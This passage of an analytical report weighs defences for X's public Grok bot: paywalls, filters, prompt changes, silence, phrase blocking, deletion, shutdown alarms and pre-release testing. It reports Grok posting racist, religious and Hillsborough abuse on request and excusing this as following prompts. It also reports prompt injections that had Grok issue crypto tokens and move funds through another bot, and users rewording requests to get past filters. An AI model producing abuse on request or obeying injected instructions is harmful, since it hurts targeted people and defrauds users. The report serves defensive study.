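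Prompts that provoke misbehavior also spread faster in public, because readers can see that they work. Users of private assistants share prompts on forums too, but readers there have to trust the claimed result or test the prompt themselves. For a public bot, how quickly developers block a successful prompt therefore matters as much as how many prompts succeed.

The last threat is that people and programs trust the bot's posts. In September 2025, The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* reported that scammers were using Grok to spread malicious links. X restricts what advertisers can put in promoted posts, so the scammers had Grok supply the link in a reply. Nati Tal of the security company Guardio Labs, who described the scheme, said the ads drew hundreds of thousands of impressions. Grok didn't have to say anything offensive for the scheme to work, because its polite, accurate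 answers came from an account that readers had reason to trust.

Other bots can also act on a chatbot's posts without question. Bankrbot, an AI agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, did so with Grok's. According to OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), Grok issued 17 tokens through Bankrbot in March 2025, one of which reached a market value of $30 million. The title suggests that Grok acted on its own, but it posts in reply to people, so users presumably prompted it. Bankrbot's developers cut off Grok's access, though evidently not permanently. In May 2026, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a disguised prompt to make the two bots transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. A toxicity filter would not have prevented this, because the damage came from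 an instruction that another program carried out.

### Limits on who may tag the bot

X has twice limited @grok to paying users, first for image requests in January 2026 and then for all tags on March 12, five days after the request about Liverpool. Pluboard reported that free users could still use Grok privately, within limits, in its own tab on X or on its website.

The football posts may not have been the reason for the limit. Landymore suggested in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change* that Musk might be saving money, or reining in the bot before SpaceX, which had recently bought xAI, went public. No published count shows whether provocation fell before X relaxed the limit.

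CIR sees one advantage in a paywall: billing details make users easier to identify and banned accounts harder to replace. It adds that X also accepts cryptocurrency, which weakens the link to a name. Paying doesn't show that a user has good intentions, either. In August, Musk, whom X would be unlikely to lock out, asked for a "vulgar" roast of Billie Eilish.

Limiting the bot according to whose post it is replying under would better protect people who never joined the conversation. Meta already lets Threads users hide its bot's replies under their own posts, though only after the bot has replied. A developer could let users stop others from tagging the bot under their posts, but someone spreading a false rumor could then block fact-checks too. A compromise would let users stop the bot from editing their photos or making jokes about them, but not from answering factual questions.

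### Narrower thread context

xAI narrowed what Grok reads in July 2025, when it told the bot not to search for its own identity after the mix-up over its surname, a change that Willison recorded. This restriction cost little, because Grok doesn't need the web to know its own name.

Limiting how much of the thread the bot reads would reduce its usefulness far more. A user who asks "is this true?" is asking about the post above, and often the argument above that. In November 2026, Grok could answer whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account only because it could look up the account's earlier posts. A bot that read only the request would be safe from hostile threads, but it couldn't help with most of what people ask.

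Developers could instead give the model the whole thread, mark it as material to discuss, and tell the model not to copy its tone. That would address the instruction about tone that xAI blamed in July. It probably wouldn't be enough alone, since a model processes its instructions and the thread as one stretch of text. xAI could readily measure how much this helps because it already has simulations of the threads that went wrong.

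### Changes to the system prompt

After the Hitler posts, xAI also rewrote Grok's general instructions. According to The Decoder, the new instructions required Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, treat X users' opinions as biased, and avoid engaging directly when it detected manipulation or provocation. Grok could ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer.

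These rules covered the July replies better than later ones. In November 2025, users asked whether Musk was fitter than LeBron James, which is neither a partisan demand nor an obvious trick. In March 2026, users openly asked for vulgar abuse, so Grok had no hidden manipulation to detect. An instruction to resist provocation works only if the model classifies the request as provocation, and a request for a roast looks like a normal creative task.

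Prompt changes are quick and easy, which also makes them risky. Grok's failures in May and July 2025 both began with text that a person or some code had added to its instructions. xAI has published Grok's prompts since May, but this helps only if the record is complete, and a line xAI blamed for the July failure was missing. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live, instead of relying on someone to copy it. Outsiders could then see the text the bot was using, though this wouldn't prevent mistakes.

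### The pre-posting filter

xAI's promise of July 8, 2025, to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted, came without details. When PolitiFact asked the company what steps it was taking against hate speech, it got no response. Outsiders therefore don't know what the filter checked or how many replies it stopped.

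Bad replies are so rare that even a fairly accurate filter can block far more good replies than bad ones. As an invented example, suppose Grok posts 314,000 replies a day and 283 of them are bad, roughly the rate in autumn 2025. A filter that catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones would stop about 255 bad replies and miss 28. It would also block about 3,100 good replies, or about 12 for every bad one it stopped.

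| Filter | Bad replies stopped | Bad replies posted | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 283 | 0 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly blocks 1% | 255 | 28 | 3,137 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly blocks 0.1% | 255 | 28 | 314 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 280 | 3 | 15,686 |

The operator could have people check the blocked replies and release the good ones. The 1% filter would block roughly 3,400 replies a day. Checking them at a minute each would take 57 hours, or about seven people working eight-hour shifts. Reading all 314,000 replies would take more than 650 people. The released replies would arrive late, but users often tag Grok hours after the opening post anyway.

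The 28 that get through add up to about 10,000 a year. If one bad reply in 10,000 went viral, the filter would reduce scandals from one every five weeks to roughly one a year. The real result would probably be worse, because the example assumes that replies are independent. On X, people look for wording that gets past the filter and then copy it, so the misses would be concentrated where the filter is weakest. The 283 also count only crude replies, and the filter in the example does nothing about polite falsehoods.

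### Why the July promise didn't stop the March posts

Eight months after xAI promised to block hate speech, @grok posted racist attacks on Islam and Hinduism and blamed Liverpool fans for the deaths at Hillsborough.

Grok's permission to be vulgar explains part of this. Social Media Today describes an "unhinged mode" that lets users ask Grok for vulgar roasts of any person or group and, citing Wired, says Musk has regularly promoted such output as a key use. It is unclear whether the March replies were written in that mode, but Grok's posts treated vulgar requests as legitimate. In one, quoted by MyJoyOnline, Grok said it had written the abuse "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts". In another, quoted by Goal, it said it followed prompts "without added censorship". A bot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but the style was evidently still available in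 August, when Grok gave Musk the vulgar roast he requested.

An operator that sells obscene insults can't simply block them. Its filter has to allow an obscene joke about Liverpool's defending but block an obscene lie about how Liverpool supporters died at Hillsborough, even though the two may use nearly the same words. To tell them apart, the filter would have to check claims against the findings of the 2016 inquests, and few filters for abusive language check facts.

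The promise may also have been narrow. It covered hate speech, and Grok wrote in March that football fans aren't a protected group under British law. A filter using that definition would allow the Hillsborough post even if it worked perfectly.

Neither explanation covers the attacks on Islam and Hinduism. Grok's summary of the law, as Harris quoted it, listed religion among the protected characteristics. The filter may have missed those posts, a request for vulgarity may have relaxed it, or xAI may have stopped using it. The permitted style most likely made things worse by steadily producing borderline replies, but it doesn't excuse letting hatred of a religion through a hate speech filter.

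### Silence instead of refusal

Some "vulgar" requests in March 2026 got no reply, which may have been deliberate. If so, xAI chose a defense that suits a public bot much better than a private assistant.

A private assistant that doesn't answer looks broken, but a missing reply on X is unremarkable because nearly four in ten tags went unanswered in autumn 2025. The filter in the example would add about 3,400 unanswered tags a day to the existing total of roughly 190,000.

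Users can screenshot, mock or argue with a public refusal, and its wording may help them work out what to change in their next attempt. If the bot doesn't reply, they have nothing to show an audience and can't be sure whether a filter blocked the reply or the server was busy.

But silence has disadvantages. Someone with an honest question doesn't learn that rewording it might help. The target of a nasty request may also be better off with a visible refusal. In May 2025, when Grok replied "I can't help with that" to requests to undress women, a woman reading the replies could at least see that the attempt had failed. Had Grok stayed silent, the request would have remained under her photo with no objection. Researchers can also count refusals, but they can't tell a deliberate silence from any other.

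A sensible rule might be for the bot to stay silent when someone asks it to write abuse, except to refuse briefly when the person targeted can see the request.

### Blocking phrases that users copy

CIR recommended this defense in January 2026, judging that developers could easily block the phrases repeated in abusive image requests without much effect on other uses. It noted that ChatGPT, which filters unsafe prompts before making an image, was "far less visibly abused". The comparison is a little unfair to Grok, since ChatGPT's images start out private, which makes abuse less visible. But ChatGPT also did far better than Grok in Reuters' private tests, so its safeguards seem to matter.

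Defences on X have a mixed record. If the missing replies in March came from a block on the word "vulgar", the block was gone by August or didn't apply to Musk. The workarounds CIR found in January suggest that a list of blocked phrases needs people to watch for new wording and add it within hours.

Phrase blocking can also stop legitimate questions. A ban on the word "Hillsborough" would prevent fans from asking for an insult, but also a teenager from asking what the inquests decided. Blocking a combination, such as a request for a roast plus the name of a disaster, would stop fewer legitimate questions. CIR also suggests watching accounts, especially new ones that make many sexual requests. Six of the 20 most prolific accounts in its data had joined in 2025, so watching new accounts would catch some of the worst offenders, though most were older.

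### Deletion

Deletion usually comes too late to stop copies from spreading. *Grok halts text posts after going off rails* reported in July 2025 that screenshots of the Hitler posts were still circulating after xAI removed the originals.

After only some of the football posts were deleted in March 2026, members of a British parliamentary committee questioned Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, about the Hillsborough posts. Fernández said that X had acted on them and that its engineers were investigating "to ensure it doesn't happen again", according to Vibe 107.6's *Elon Musk's X grilled over appalling and offensive Grok posts on Hillsborough*. Harris had reported no change to the safeguards around vulgar requests.

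AI Forensics points out that platforms moderate users' posts after they appear, whereas a company that generates the posts can also act beforehand, through training, instructions and filters. Deletion is still worth doing because it keeps the people a reply insults from coming across it again, but an operator that relies on it is moderating its own bot as if it were another user.

### Shutdown

Shutting the bot down has the clearest record of any defense. When @grok came back after xAI froze its replies in July 2025, the flood of praise for Hitler didn't resume. That was probably because xAI had removed the old instructions, but the shutdown stopped the damage until xAI found them. Users also lost fairly little, because they could still talk to the bot in the private tab, as KEYT reported.

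Shutdown depends on someone deciding to do it. The faulty update ran for 16 hours, much of that time overnight in California, and an automatic alarm could have stopped it sooner. At the autumn 2025 rate, Grok would post about 12 crude replies in an average hour. Members of Congress counted more than 100 uses of a single neo-Nazi trope in one hour of July 8, so an alarm set at 50 crude replies an hour would have gone off if the system recognized the trope. A toxicity detector might well have missed it. A simpler alarm for any unusual phrase that the bot suddenly repeats dozens of times would have had a better chance, and it would also have caught Grok's remarks about South Africa in May.

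Such an alarm could switch replies off until a person had checked them. A false alarm would interrupt Grok's public replies for an hour or two, but the private assistant would keep running. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, which suggests that a bot should stay off until somebody deliberately restarts it.

### Testing before release

In a July 2025 letter published on the U.S. Senate website, members of Congress asked xAI how it had tested its May and July updates before release, and whether the tests had shown any warning signs. They also asked what checks it had introduced after promising in May to stop unreviewed prompt changes. These are the right questions because the July failure came from code that ran before the model, so testing the published prompt alone would have missed it. Testers need to run the whole system and save the exact text that the model receives.

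Testers should start with single prompts, since plain requests caused much of the misbehavior on X. They can ask for roasts, personas and edited photos, and vary the target among a football club, a religion, a dead person and a private individual. They should add phrases that users type, such as "don't hold back". Scoring should cover false accusations and insults to third parties as well as swearing.

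Developers then need to test the same requests in threads with several people. A tester might ask "Who is this?" beneath a neutral post, an angry argument and a string of antisemitic jokes. If the answers are worse in the more hostile threads, the context is responsible, because nothing else has changed. Some threads should contain an earlier bad reply by the bot. Others should contain instructions or links planted by a stranger, to see whether the bot repeats them where a reader or another program might act on them.

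Migliarini and colleagues' collection of Grok threads could give testers realistic material, and a script lets researchers retrieve the original posts. The collection lacks the deleted posts, so testers would also have to write hateful threads themselves or reconstruct them from screenshots.

Rare failures also take many trials to find. If a bot goes wrong in 0.09% of replies, a test with 500 prompts has a 64% chance of finding no failures. Testers would need about 3,300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A human team can't write that many good threads for every update, so the last stage of testing should use live traffic without posting the results. For an hour, the new version would draft answers to real tags while the old version continued to reply. At Grok's autumn volume, that would produce about 13,000 drafts to compare with the published answers. If xAI had done this on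 the night of July 7, the drafts would probably have looked strange by the next morning, before anyone on X had read them.

Private assistants also need most of these tests, but they can skip many of the ones with multi-person threads unless they read group chats or search social media.

### What restriction costs

Most requests to Grok seek information or verification, and Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users called on it just once. A paywall affects these one-time users most, because hardly anyone will buy a subscription to ask a single question.

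Fact-checking is the biggest loss. X's other tool for it is Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections that appear under a post if enough raters find them helpful. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Of these, 84.4% had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one on display.

Community Notes also can't confirm that a post is true. Contributors may write such a note, but X's rules don't allow it to appear under the post. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, so Community Notes couldn't have shown the same verdict on about half of them. Some of those verdicts will have been wrong, given how often Grok disagreed with other checkers. Free users who lost the public bot could still paste a claim into the private one. Bystanders would no longer see the answer, but most replies had only a few dozen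 readers.

People who correct others may also lose the protection that Grok seemed to give them in Caramancion's small study. Pasting a private answer into the thread might not protect them in the same way, because it would appear under their own names.

Developers also face the charge of censorship, which Reason (2026) raised over the football posts. Some users want fewer limits too. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) takes its title from one of the consumer complaints about Grok that Novak obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission. A company that declines to publish insults under its own name is making an editorial choice, as a newspaper does, which is very different from the state banning them. But when filters are silent, users can't see who wanted a reply blocked or why, so they can't easily tell the two apart.

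xAI could answer part of the charge by publishing its rules for blocked replies, with monthly totals for each category and a separate count of those blocked at a government's request. People would still argue about the rules, but they would know what they were.
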